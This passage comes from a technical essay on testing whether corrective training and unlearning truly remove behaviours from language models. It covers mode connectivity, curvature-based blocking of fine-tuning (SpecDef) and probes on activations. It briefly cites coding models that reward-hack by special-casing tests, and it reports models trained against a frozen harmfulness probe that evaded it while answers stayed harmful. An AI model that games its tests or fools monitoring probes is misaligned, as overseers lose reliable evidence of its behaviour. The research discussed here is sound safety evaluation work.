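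Lubana and colleagues exclude rescaling because ordinary training reaches only a tiny fraction of the rescaled solutions. Training with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, tends to keep the layers balanced. That assumption is fair for a model nobody has deliberately altered, but it leaves out obstruction. Rosati and colleagues found that function-preserving rescaling can change how fast a capability returns. A developer who used it to slow relearning could also create a barrier on the straight path, even though the mechanism would still be there.

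Differences in neuron order can also create false barriers. Suppose a toy network has two hidden units and returns (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. In one model, the first unit has weights (2, 3) and the second has (0, 0). In the other, the units are swapped. Both models return 6x, but halfway between them each unit has weights (1, 1.5), so the output is 3x and the loss is 4.5. Swapping the units back removes the barrier. Real layers contain hundreds or thousands of interchangeable neurons, and there is no reason to expect two networks that start from different random weights to have them in the same order.

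Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other often lowers the barrier. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, with the right reordering, all solutions that ordinary training finds for a sufficiently wide network are linearly connected. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found that reordering eliminated the barrier in wide networks but not in narrow ones. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, likewise report large barriers after reordering in ResNet-20 at standard and double width.

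*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that transformers allow more changes of this kind than reordering. For instance, attention compares words by multiplying two vectors called the query and the key. In simple versions of attention, transforming all the queries by any invertible matrix leaves the outputs unchanged if the keys are transformed to match. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) searched over many such transformations to align pairs of independently trained language models.

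| Alignment of two Pythia models with 1 billion weights | Barrier in loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| none | 4.60 |
| making the weights as similar as possible | 4.75 |
| adjusting both models to lower the loss along the path | 0.23 |

Nearly all of the original barrier therefore came from how the two models arranged their weights. The successful search minimised the loss along the path, so a low loss shows that a good alignment exists. If a barrier remains, the search may only have failed to find one. Li and Shen found a much higher barrier between OLMo models with 7 billion weights, and they suggest that training data, initial weights and the course of training may all contribute.

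Neuron order matters little when comparing a corrected model with its original checkpoint, because corrective training starts with the neurons already in place and usually changes the weights only slightly. It matters much more when the comparison is with a clean reference trained from a different random start, where a barrier can't count as evidence of a different mechanism until the experimenter has aligned the two models' neurons.

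### Unlearned language models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, made both comparisons with language models. They used five unlearning methods and three benchmarks: TOFU (invented authors), MUSE (news articles and books) and WMDP (hazardous cyber-security questions). They tested 16 points on each path.

The mixed models stayed close to the original checkpoint for much of the path to the unlearned model, and strong forgetting appeared only late. On MUSE, word-for-word recall of the text fell first, and answers to questions about its content got worse later. Cheng and Amiri conclude that unlearning first suppresses the wording and affects the knowledge only later. But points on a straight line aren't stages of training, and reciting a passage is harder than answering a question about it. A model that gets each word right with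 a probability of 0.95 would recite a 50-word passage without error only 8 per cent of the time, but would get a one-word answer right 95 per cent of the time. The benchmark reduces this difference by giving credit for partial matches. Word-for-word recall could still fall first even if wording and knowledge faded together.

Late forgetting suggests that the unlearning is fragile, since a short step back towards the old weights would undo it, much as rounding did. However, the old behaviour must return somewhere on the way back, whatever the corrected model has kept, because the old model has it. A useful test would compare how soon the behaviour returns when starting from the corrected model and from the clean reference. In the toy model, moving a tenth of the way towards (2, 3) gives an output of 0.6x from the corrected model at (0, 3), but only 0.24x from the clean reference at (0, 1).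 An earlier return from the corrected model would be some evidence of a residue, although rescaling could distort this comparison too.

NPO was the only method that showed a smooth connection to the retrained model in how much it had forgotten. The other methods showed none, even when general performance was similar at both ends of the path. Cheng and Amiri infer that NPO works in a similar way to retraining and that the other methods don't. Their inference about NPO treats a connection as proof of a shared mechanism, which is the direction that Lubana and colleagues did not claim.

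The relearning evidence also counts against the inference. When Chen and colleagues ran NPO on the same benchmark of invented authors, the unlearned model relearned the facts much faster than the clean reference did. The two teams trained their models separately, so the comparison is indirect. The toy model shows how connected models can differ in this way. Every point between (0, 3) and (0, 1) has a = 0 and outputs zero, so there is no barrier, yet the model at (0, 3) relearns the behaviour much faster than the one at (0, 1).

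A barrier between two unlearned models doesn't necessarily mean that they forgot different things. Cheng and Amiri compared pairs of models unlearned with the same method, measuring the barrier as the rise above the worse endpoint. When the two runs differed only in their random seed, the largest barrier on the forgetting measures was 3.0. It was 8.8 when only one run used a planned order of examples, and 8.1 when only one used an optimiser that takes the curvature of the loss into account. The unlearning objective was the same in each pair, so changing the training procedure was enough to raise the barrier.

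Models on a smooth path can also differ in what they reveal about their training data. Cheng and Amiri connected two models trained with RMU to unlearn news articles. Verbatim recall, knowledge of the articles and knowledge the models were meant to keep hardly changed along the path, but a measure of privacy leakage, ideally near zero, ranged from +100 to −100.

Cheng and Amiri also used the path to make unlearning harder to reverse. They took three models from the path between two versions unlearned with NPO and averaged their weights with those of the endpoints. On the cyber-security questions, the averaged model scored 21.5 per cent, compared with 24.1 for ordinary NPO and 63.7 for the original checkpoint. Both unlearned models scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the averaged model's lower score isn't evidence of deeper forgetting. When both were then fine-tuned on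 general Wikipedia text, the averaged model regained the knowledge more slowly. Cheng and Amiri attribute this to a flatter loss around the averaged weights, which would mean that averaging obstructed relearning. But averaging may also have removed some of the knowledge, and the slower relearning is consistent with either explanation.

### Whether fine-tuned models ever leave the path

Corrective training starts from the original checkpoint, so a corrected language model shares all of its earlier training, including pretraining, with the original. The ResNet-20 copies needed to share only 3 per cent of their training to stay connected. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained weights. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) gives the two usual conditions for linear connectivity as a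 shared early part of training and alignment. Even extensive later training may not break the connection. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that mixing the weights of an instruction-following language model and a reasoning model gives well-behaved models.

Larger models may be even less likely to have barriers. Cheng and Amiri found that the largest barrier between two unlearned models was 18.1 for a model with 1 billion weights and a forget set of 1 per cent, and 0.0 for a model with 8 billion weights and a forget set of 10 per cent. Unlearning was also worse in the smoother cases, so a smooth path there may connect two models that both failed to unlearn.

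If nearly every fine-tuned model stays connected to its original checkpoint, the absence of a barrier is almost no evidence of suppression. Suppose 95 per cent of suppressed models and 90 per cent of models with real removal were connected to their originals. Finding a connection would raise the odds of suppression by a factor of only 1.06. Siddiqui and colleagues' contrast between SCRUB and retraining can't be used to estimate the real percentages, because their retrained network shared only its initial weights with the original. A better comparison would start the clean reference from the same pretrained model, just before the training that introduced the behaviour. If the path from this reference to the original has no barrier either, the test can't distinguish suppression from removal. A barrier seems unlikely for facts learned in a short later phase, since Chen and colleagues' clean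 references lay so close to the original checkpoints.

Fine-tuning can still produce a barrier. Lubana and colleagues found barriers at large learning rates, and also at small ones when the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original training. Those networks had learned nothing about the pictures, so fine-tuning had to build a new way of classifying them. By contrast, a coding model that sometimes special-cases its tests can usually write general solutions already, so correcting it may need only a small change in which ability it uses. In that case there should be no barrier, whether the training suppressed the habit or removed it.

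## What does the curvature of the loss show about slow relearning?

Curvature describes how sharply the loss bends as a single model's weights move away from their current values. Sharp curvature can slow relearning by limiting how large each training update can be. A developer can create it without changing any of the model's outputs, and so without removing anything.

### How one steep direction slows the others

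The Hessian gives how fast the gradient changes, with one entry for every pair of weights. Each eigenvector is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A large positive eigenvalue means the loss rises steeply on both sides, and an eigenvalue near zero means the slope hardly changes.

The loss ½(400u² + v²) is lowest when u and v are both zero. Its curvature is 400 along u and 1 along v. A gradient descent update with step size η multiplies u by 1 − 400η and v by 1 − η. If η is above 0.005, u overshoots zero and ends up farther away each time, so training diverges. A step size of 1/400 brings u to zero in one update, but it multiplies v by only 0.9975, so v needs about 277 updates to fall by half. Without the steep direction, a step size of 1 would bring v to zero in a single update.

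Training is slow here because the curvature in the steepest direction is 400 times the curvature in the flattest. This ratio is called the condition number. Dividing both curvatures by 100 would not slow training, because a step 100 times larger would then be safe and v would still halve in 277 updates.

Trained networks often show this contrast. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) computed the Hessian of a small GPT-style model trained on a simple letter-shifting task with Shakespeare's text. The largest eigenvalue was about 217, and most of the others were near zero. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers usually estimate only a few of its properties. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) estimates the largest eigenvalue with 50 steps of power iteration. Each step multiplies a direction, initially random, by the Hessian and rescales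 the result to length 1. The multiplication stretches the direction most along the steepest axis, so the direction gradually turns towards that axis. This doesn't require the whole matrix, because the change in the gradient after a tiny step in a direction, divided by the step's length, approximates the product of the Hessian and that direction.

### Raising curvature without changing outputs

In the toy model that returns abx, with the loss ½(ab − 6)², the largest eigenvalue is a² + b² wherever ab = 6. It is 13 at (2, 3) and about 400 at (20, 0.3), although both models return 6x. The largest stable step falls from about 0.15 to 0.005. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) shows that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network against each other can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. The queries and keys in a transformer's attention layers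 allow a similar rescaling. Curvature therefore depends on the particular weights and can differ greatly between models that compute the same function.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, used this freedom to make language models hard to train. They start from a theorem that links curvature to the singular values of the weight matrices. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the Hessian, it equals the largest eigenvalue in absolute size. The theorem applies when some block of the Hessian is a product of three matrices, ABC, in which B is one of the network's weight matrices. In that case

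σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two matrices, and the cosines measure how well the main directions of neighbouring matrices line up. If the other factors stay well above zero, stretching one weight matrix raises the curvature in proportion. In tiny three-layer networks, increasing the largest singular value of one matrix from 1 to 1,000 raised that of the Hessian from an average of 1.5 to 580. The theorem's lower bound averaged 309. When the directions line up badly, the bound guarantees very little.

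Their method, Spectral Deformation or SpecDef, has four steps.

1. Choose a few layers. The main experiments on language models used five, picked at random.
2. Split each layer's weight matrix into directions by singular value decomposition.
3. Multiply the 25 largest singular values by a factor α, such as 10,000.
4. Insert an extra linear layer next to it that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

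The two changes cancel, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. Even when α was a billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most about one point. The aim is to push the largest stable learning rate (the step size in training) below the smallest rate at which a model still learns. Many language models learn nothing at rates under about 10⁻⁶. Once the curvature is high enough, any rate high enough to change the model much also breaks it.

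SpecDef therefore gives researchers a known case of blocking without removal on which to check any proposed test. Rosati and colleagues applied it to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights that had undergone no unlearning and answered 51 per cent of a set of hazardous biology questions correctly. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the score above 60 per cent in 93 updates at the lowest learning rate and 16 at the highest. With α set to a million, every run diverged within 10 updates, whatever the learning rate. Anyone who took failure to relearn as proof of removal would wrongly conclude that the model had lost its knowledge of biology, even though it still answered about half the questions correctly.

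SpecDef had the same effect on a behaviour, refusing harmful questions. An ordinary Llama model took 293 updates at the lowest learning rate before a classifier judged more than 60 per cent of its answers to harmful questions to be harmful. With α set to a million, all the runs again diverged within 10 updates. The model's refusals were the same before and after SpecDef, so the change in its resistance to training is not evidence of how deeply it had learned to refuse.

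Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on this kind of defence. If a network's inputs are bounded and its activation functions don't amplify signals, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. Someone who knows that a developer has stretched the matrices can reverse the effect with another change that preserves the outputs, with overhead that grows linearly with the size of the model. In a small model with all its layers altered, the reversal required roughly 4 to 10 times as many weights, depending on α. The theorem rules out lasting protection against a capable attacker. An auditor who suspects this kind of obstruction could also reverse it before timing how fast a behaviour returns.

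### The same models at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences by fine-tuning each model on the biology questions. They stopped a run when accuracy passed 60 per cent, when perplexity doubled, or after 510 updates. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and they took a doubling as a sign of divergence. The table gives the average number of updates over three runs, with the final accuracy in brackets. ELM and NPO are unlearning methods, and NPO-SAM is a version of NPO designed to produce a flatter loss. RepNoise disrupts the activations that harmful text produces, and TAR trains a model against simulated attempts to fine-tune it.

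| Model | Accuracy at start | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no unlearning | 0.482 | 93 (0.607) | 30 (0.651) | 20 (0.629) | 10 (0.609) |
| ELM | 0.204 | 120 (0.607) | 33 (0.635) | 23 (0.621) | 20 (0.671) |
| RepNoise | 0.325 | 510 (0.468) | 40 (0.629) | 30 (0.627) | 33 (0.650) |
| TAR | 0.290 | 510 (0.307) | 126 (0.609) | 66 (0.638) | 66 (0.618) |
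| NPO | 0.282 | 510 (0.506) | 66 (0.613) | 40 (0.616) | 46 (0.631) |
| NPO-SAM | 0.275 | 510 (0.456) | 73 (0.605) | 43 (0.626) | 63 (0.651) |
| ELM with SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 0.204 | 10 (0.195), diverged | 10 (0.171), diverged | 10 (0.191), diverged | 10 (0.195), diverged |

At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model hardly improved in 510 updates, which looks like removal, but at ten times that rate it recovered in about 66. Both runs started from the same weights, and so from the same contents and curvature. RepNoise also seems far more resistant than ELM at 10⁻⁶ but only slightly more at 10⁻⁵, where it recovered in 30 updates and ELM in 23. A relearning time measured at a single learning rate may therefore mainly reflect how well that rate suits the model.

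In the SpecDef row, 10 updates is the point at which the runs broke down, and accuracy never rose above its starting level. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defender, because an attacker gains nothing from a broken model. But a diverged run doesn't show whether the behaviour was removed. Before SpecDef was applied, the ELM model recovered in 120 updates or fewer. SpecDef changed none of the model's outputs, so there is no reason to think it removed whatever made that recovery possible.

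One of the ten defences is close to a clean reference. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained a model on text after filtering out hazardous biology. At the highest learning rate, this model needed 126 updates to pass 60 per cent accuracy, even though it started from a higher accuracy (40.8 per cent) than the nine models whose developers had tried to suppress or unlearn the knowledge. Those nine needed 20 to 66 updates. We would expect this difference if all nine still had a residue of the knowledge. But the comparison is rough, because the filtered model was pretrained separately and even its unfiltered counterpart needs higher learning rates than Llama does.

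### Flatness as a defence

If steep curvature slows relearning, it's surprising that another group of researchers tries to slow it by making the loss flatter. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, adapted sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique that others had developed to help models generalise. It acts on the forget loss, which is low when the model has stopped producing the forgotten material. Before each update, the method finds the small change in the weights that would raise this loss most, and so do most to undo the unlearning. It computes the gradient at the changed weights, then applies the update to the real ones. For a small change of length ρ, this is roughly the same as minimising

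forget loss + ρ × (length of its gradient),

so the method favours weights around which the forget loss has little slope.

The main experiments tested Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, on hazardous biology questions. After unlearning with either ordinary NPO or NPO with SAM, the model's accuracy was about 26 per cent, close to guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a few examples from the forget set.

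| Fine-tuning | Accuracy, NPO | Accuracy, NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |

SAM clearly delayed the recovery, but much of the knowledge had returned after 60 examples. Four other ways of smoothing the loss also helped, though most helped less. One of them averages the weights from several points in training, much as Cheng and Amiri average models along a path. It did nearly as well as SAM after 20 examples, but after 60 it was only three points better than ordinary NPO. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) has since applied the sharpness-aware approach to hallucinations in models that process both images and text.

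The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two groups work on different quantities.

| | SpecDef | Sharpness-aware unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Which loss | whatever loss later training minimises | the forget loss used for unlearning |
| Around which weights | the released weights and those that training then reaches | the unlearned weights, within a distance of 0.01 |
| In which direction | the steepest one | the one in which the forget loss rises fastest |
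| Intended change | higher curvature | less slope, and with it lower curvature |

Fan and colleagues also plotted a third quantity, the model's prediction loss on the forget set, along two random directions. The plot was sharply peaked for ordinary NPO and much smoother for the SAM version. Such a plot shows roughly the average curvature and can easily miss the direction of highest curvature. If a model had a million weights and the Hessian of its loss had one eigenvalue of 217 and the rest zero, the average curvature along a random direction would be about 0.0002. The plot would look flat even though the one sharply curved direction would still limit the learning rate.

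Raising the curvature in one direction or lowering it in another can slow relearning. In the example with curvatures of 400 and 1, raising the 400 forces a smaller step. Lowering the 1 to 0.01 also slows training, since v then needs about 27,700 updates to fall by half at a step of 1/400. But flatness slows relearning only if some other direction remains steep enough to rule out a larger step. Rosati and colleagues raise this objection to flattening the whole loss, and their table supports it. The NPO-SAM model had not recovered after 510 updates at the lowest learning rate, but at ten times that rate it recovered in 43 updates, almost the same as ordinary NPO. They also fine-tuned on about 1,000 questions, far more than the 20 to 60 examples used in the tests where SAM had an advantage.

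They looked for the mechanism behind the earlier defences and found no sign of raised curvature. The singular values of the weight matrices in the TAR, RepNoise and NPO-SAM models were close to those of the original Llama model, with none above about 15. In runs where RepNoise and NPO resisted relearning, the gradients became small and the loss stopped falling. The researchers infer that these models have flat directions specific to the hazardous material. To test this, they stretched the weight matrices moderately, which made it easier to move along such directions. The NPO-SAM model then recovered in about 70 updates and the RepNoise model in 26, whereas neither had recovered in 510 updates before. The ordinary Llama model also sped up, from 100 updates to 20, so some of the gain was unrelated to the defences. The evidence is also indirect, because it comes from weights, gradients and training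 speed rather than measurements of curvature.

Xiao and colleagues give a similar account of Sondej and Yang's unlearning method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations. The method filters its updates to avoid the main directions of the activations and gradients. If those are also the steepest directions of the relearning loss, the weight changes that cause forgetting lie in flatter ones. In the example with curvatures of 400 and 1, relearning with a step size of 1/400 would reverse a change along the steep direction in one update, but half of a change along the flat direction would remain after 277 updates. Forgetting can therefore last longer because the changes lie in flatter directions, even if the method removed no more than another would.

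### What high curvature can and cannot reveal

The toy model shows why the largest eigenvalue alone is a poor predictor of relearning time. The four models below all output zero or almost zero, and each is then trained with 6x as the target output.

| Weights (a, b) | Largest eigenvalue | Length of gradient | Updates to pass ab = 5 at a step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3), the corrected model | 12 | 18 | 16 |
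| (0, 1), the clean reference | 6.5 | 6 | about 40 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 6.0 | 0.08 | more than 100 |
| (0, 30) | 900 | 180 | diverges |

The corrected model has higher curvature than the clean reference but relearns faster. The model at (0.01, 0.01) has the lowest curvature and is the slowest of those that recover, because its gradient is tiny at the start. Training diverges for the model at (0, 30), as it does for a model treated with SpecDef. Reducing the step size to 1/900, however, restores the behaviour in a single update, because the behaviour returns along the steep direction. High curvature obstructs relearning only if the behaviour has to return along a much flatter direction.

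*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of defences that rely on the condition number. The standard theorem puts an upper limit on the error that remains after a given number of updates. A high condition number makes that limit fall slowly, but the actual error may fall much faster. The paper's bounds also depend on the size of the gradients, so its method tries to make the loss for harmful training both badly conditioned and nearly flat at the start. Its proofs assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction. That isn't true at (0.01, 0.01), where the eigenvalues are about 6 and −6. The condition number there, calculated from their absolute values, is only about 1, yet relearning is slow.

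A developer can also obstruct learning just by making gradients small, which a test for steepness could miss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, push the inputs of selected units far enough below zero that their activation functions become almost flat. Little gradient then passes through those units when someone trains on the forbidden material. To test whether a few units matter that much, they taught a model facts about invented authors that it had never learned. Blocking updates through the 10 per cent of channels that seemed most involved cut the amount it learned by 24 per cent, although the forward computation was the same. The slower learning can't have come from removal, because the model had no knowledge of these facts to remove.

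High curvature is still a useful warning. Defences trained in the usual way left the weight matrices close to those of the original model, so if a corrected model gives the same outputs as its original checkpoint on ordinary tasks but has thousands of times the curvature, someone has probably rescaled its weights. An auditor can check for rescaling with less computation by comparing the singular values of the weight matrices. Rescaling would mean that slow relearning is no evidence of removal in that model, but it would not show that a residue exists, because SpecDef would have the same effect on a clean reference. Normal curvature rules out only this kind of obstruction.

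Small differences in curvature are hard to interpret, partly because the estimates are noisy. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, estimated how much unlearning changed the diagonal of the Hessian, which gives the curvature for each weight. Three methods barely changed the model according to a separate measure based on Fisher information, yet their curvature estimates shifted by about 22 per cent on the forget set and by 27 to 29 per cent on general text. Random sampling in the estimate probably accounts for most of this. RMU produced a much larger shift of 52 per cent on the forget set, but a shift of 25 per cent would mean little. The thousandfold increases that SpecDef aims for should be much easier to detect.

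In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so the loss can also be flat because the model no longer tries the reward hack. If corrective training has made special-casing so rare that none of the sampled programs does it, the flawed reward produces no gradient towards it, however much of the old mechanism remains. The behaviour would then return slowly until the first few successful attempts, and possibly very quickly after that. Training the corrected model directly on a few special-cased programs would avoid this delay.

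Rosati and colleagues suggest that raising curvature could help stop models from learning to hack their rewards during later training, but they did not test this. SpecDef currently blocks training on all data, so a coding model protected with it also couldn't learn to program better. Measuring how long the model takes to learn an unrelated task would therefore reveal that its training is blocked.

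## Can a probe still read a suppressed behaviour in the activations?

Distance, straight paths and curvature all describe a model's weights. A probe is a small classifier that instead uses the model's activations to predict a property, such as the answer to a question. If a model no longer gives an answer but a probe can still find it in the activations, the correction did not remove all the information. This doesn't show that the behaviour would come back, because a model can contain information it never uses.

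### How a probe works

Training a probe takes four steps.

1. Collect inputs with known labels, such as prompts about people, each labelled with the person's birth city.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations at one layer and one position in the text.
3. Fit the probe's own weights w and offset b so that the score w · h + b separates the labels, where h is the vector of activations. The model's weights stay fixed.
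4. Score the probe on inputs it has not seen.

A linear probe scores each example with a weighted sum of its activations. Researchers report either the probe's accuracy or its AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a high result on either measure shows that the information is present, but not that the model relies on it, and that a low result may only mean that the probe is too simple.

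The toy model that returns abx has one activation, the hidden value ax, which it multiplies by b. At (a, b) = (2, 0) the hidden value is 2x, so a probe can recover the input perfectly. At (0, 3) the hidden value is always zero, so a probe can't recover anything about the input. Both models output zero for every input. Under the relearning procedure used earlier, the model at (0, 3) relearns faster, taking 16 updates to pass ab = 5, compared with 25 for the model at (2, 0). A probe could also recover the input perfectly from a clean reference at (1, 0), although that model never had the behaviour.

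Language models can be in the same state as the toy model at (2, 0). *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, can be completely unaffected by a direction in the activations. The outputs then contain no information about the forgotten material, even if the activations hold a lot of that information along that direction.

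### Five controls

A probe's score means little without a comparison, and each of the usual controls rules out a different mistake.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Held-out items | the probe has memorised its training examples |
| Shuffled labels | the score is luck, given the number of examples |
| Matched text | the probe has learned a difference in wording |
| Untrained network | any network of this shape would pass the information on |
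| Clean reference | a model that never learned the material would give the same reading |

Kaleem trained probes to predict which of 12 cities a person came from, and tested them on people who weren't in the training prompts so that they couldn't succeed by memorising name-city pairs. In the never-taught model, the probes were right about 10 per cent of the time, close to the 8 per cent expected from guessing. He then compared the probes' scores for the forgotten people in the suppressed and never-taught models. At the last layer the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89, whereas the outputs had barely separated the two kinds of model. For never-taught models trained with different random seeds, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.56. The probes could therefore detect facts that were suppressed in the outputs, at least in models whose lower layers held those facts by construction.

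The clean reference matters even more when the forgotten material resembles material the model has kept. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) froze image classifiers that had unlearned one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and trained a new linear layer on all ten. This probe recognised 98.2 per cent of the forgotten class in the original network and 45.1 per cent in a network retrained without that class, where guessing would give about 10 per cent. The retrained network had never seen the class, but the features it had learned from the other nine were enough to recognise many of the images. Comparing its score only with chance would therefore wrongly suggest that it held a residue of the forgotten class.

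Four unlearned networks almost never output the forgotten class, but the probe identified it 70 to 83 per cent of the time, well above the clean reference. For the network unlearned with SCRUB, the probe's rate was 46.0 per cent, almost the same as the reference. Yet SCRUB had failed Siddiqui and colleagues' relearning test, although they had used it to remove individual images rather than a whole class.

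### Frozen and refitted probes

An auditor can fit a probe on the original checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the corrected model, or refit it on the corrected model's activations. A frozen probe can fail because the activations have moved, even if they still hold the information. Suppose harmful answers score 3, benign ones score −1, and the probe labels everything above zero harmful. If the correction lowers every score by 4, harmful answers score −1 and benign ones −5. The frozen probe then labels everything benign, but a refitted probe can put its boundary at −3 and separate them as well as before.

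*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this pattern in models that complied with harmful requests. The experimenters trained the models to make a harmfulness probe score their answers as benign. With a frozen probe, the models soon achieved this, but the harmfulness of their answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and benign answers had shifted across the probe's boundary together and remained separable. When the experimenters kept updating the probe during training, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees and harmful compliance fell substantially. The same method raised another model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe.

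New probes fitted to the models trained with updated probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty. The AUROC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the models that weren't trained against probes. For dishonesty it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. These scores aren't evidence that the old behaviour was merely suppressed, because the experimenters fitted the probes on answers written in advance. A high score therefore shows that the model distinguishes harmful text from benign text. A model that had never complied with a harmful request would probably do so too, just as a clean reference could recognise a special-cased program without being inclined to write one.

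Ordinary training also weakens frozen probes, though often not by much. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites work by Shrivastava and Holtzman in which probes trained on base models often still worked after instruction tuning. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a coding reward lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. The frozen probe had become less suited to the later model, but the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much information the model lost and how much it only rearranged.

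### A probe for memorised text

Most probes are trained to detect a particular fact or class. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested for a more general property, whether a language model has memorised a passage. For example, Pythia-70M, a small open model, reproduces the start of the MIT software licence almost word for word. Because a probe can distinguish that licence from another text by its words alone, they tested whether a probe trained on several memorised texts could also detect one left out of the probe's training.

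They collected five to eight memorised texts for each model, including software licences, code snippets and web boilerplate. For each text they wrote two paraphrases in a similar style that the model could not recite. They placed every text after each of 24 neutral openings to vary the probe's inputs. At each layer they left out one memorised text and its first paraphrase, trained a probe to separate the remaining memorised texts from their paraphrases, and tested it on the pair left out. They repeated this for every pair.

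Rupa and Andy compared the result with two nulls, which are scores to expect without memorisation. For the first, they shuffled the training labels, which gave an accuracy of about 0.5. For the second, they applied the same procedure to the two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. Accuracy reached roughly 0.7 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in those of Mistral-7B, so a probe can often separate similar texts without any memorisation. They subtracted this second null from the accuracy on memorised texts. At the last layer of Pythia-70M, the gap is 0.992 − 0.455, or about 0.54.

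| Model | Average gap over the layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, eight texts | 0.347 | 0.537, layer 6 of 6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.191 | 0.449, layer 21 of 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.297 | 0.471, layer 11 of 32 |
| Pythia-70M, seven texts | 0.323 | 0.643, layer 4 |
| Pythia-70M with random weights, seven texts | 0.188 | 0.327, layer 1 |

The last row is a problem for the method because a network with random weights, which has memorised nothing, has an average gap nearly three fifths of the trained network's. The probe must be reading some difference between the texts that the second null doesn't capture. This could happen with the MIT licence, where the original begins by granting permission and both paraphrases begin by refusing it. A probe could separate the original from the paraphrases by meaning or vocabulary, and the two paraphrases would still be hard to tell apart.

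The later layers give better evidence. By the last layer, the gap had fallen to −0.042 in the random network but was still 0.241 in the trained one, so training had added a difference that the wording doesn't explain. However, when Rupa and Andy matched the vocabulary of memorised and control passages, accuracy was only 0.59 to 0.73, so the effect of memorisation itself may be much smaller than the reported gaps.

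The gap reached 0.413 in another run of the test, on 30 passages confirmed to be in Pythia's training data. The controls in this run were other training passages, chosen because the model reproduced them worst. Passages that a model reproduces well may also be more repetitive, and the probe could have detected that repetition.

### Probe readings after unlearning

Rupa and Andy next trained a tiny transformer, with about 810,000 weights, to complete one secret sentence, then applied five published unlearning methods. Four of them made the model almost never produce the secret, while the fifth, gradient ascent, left it intact. The probe's accuracy was 1.000 after all five, but this result is not decisive. A model with one secret gives the probe only one memorised item, so the setup guarantees a perfect score, as Rupa and Andy acknowledge when they repeat the experiment with other secrets.

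A second version of the model had memorised nine secrets, so they could leave one out. They tried to remove the secrets in two ways. MEMIT, which directly edits the weights that store an association, reduced recall from 0.978 to 0.00008. The other method was distillation, which reduced recall to 0.00003. They trained the model to imitate a clean teacher that had seen the same openings with random continuations, and so never had a fixed secret to memorise.

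| Model | Input to the first layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nine secrets memorised | 0.656 | 0.739 | 0.883 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Edited with MEMIT | 0.656 | 0.739 | 0.867 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Distilled from the clean teacher | 0.656 | 0.733 | 0.867 | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| Clean teacher | 0.661 | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.533 |

The probe's score of 0.922 on the distilled model is well above what it gives on a clean model. The proper clean reference is the teacher, on which the probe scored 0.589 at the same layer and never more than 0.661, so a score of 0.65 would not be evidence of memorisation in this experiment. The distilled model behaves like one that never memorised anything, but its high score is not a false positive, because the model started from the weights of the one that had memorised the secrets, and distillation only trained it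 to match the teacher's outputs.

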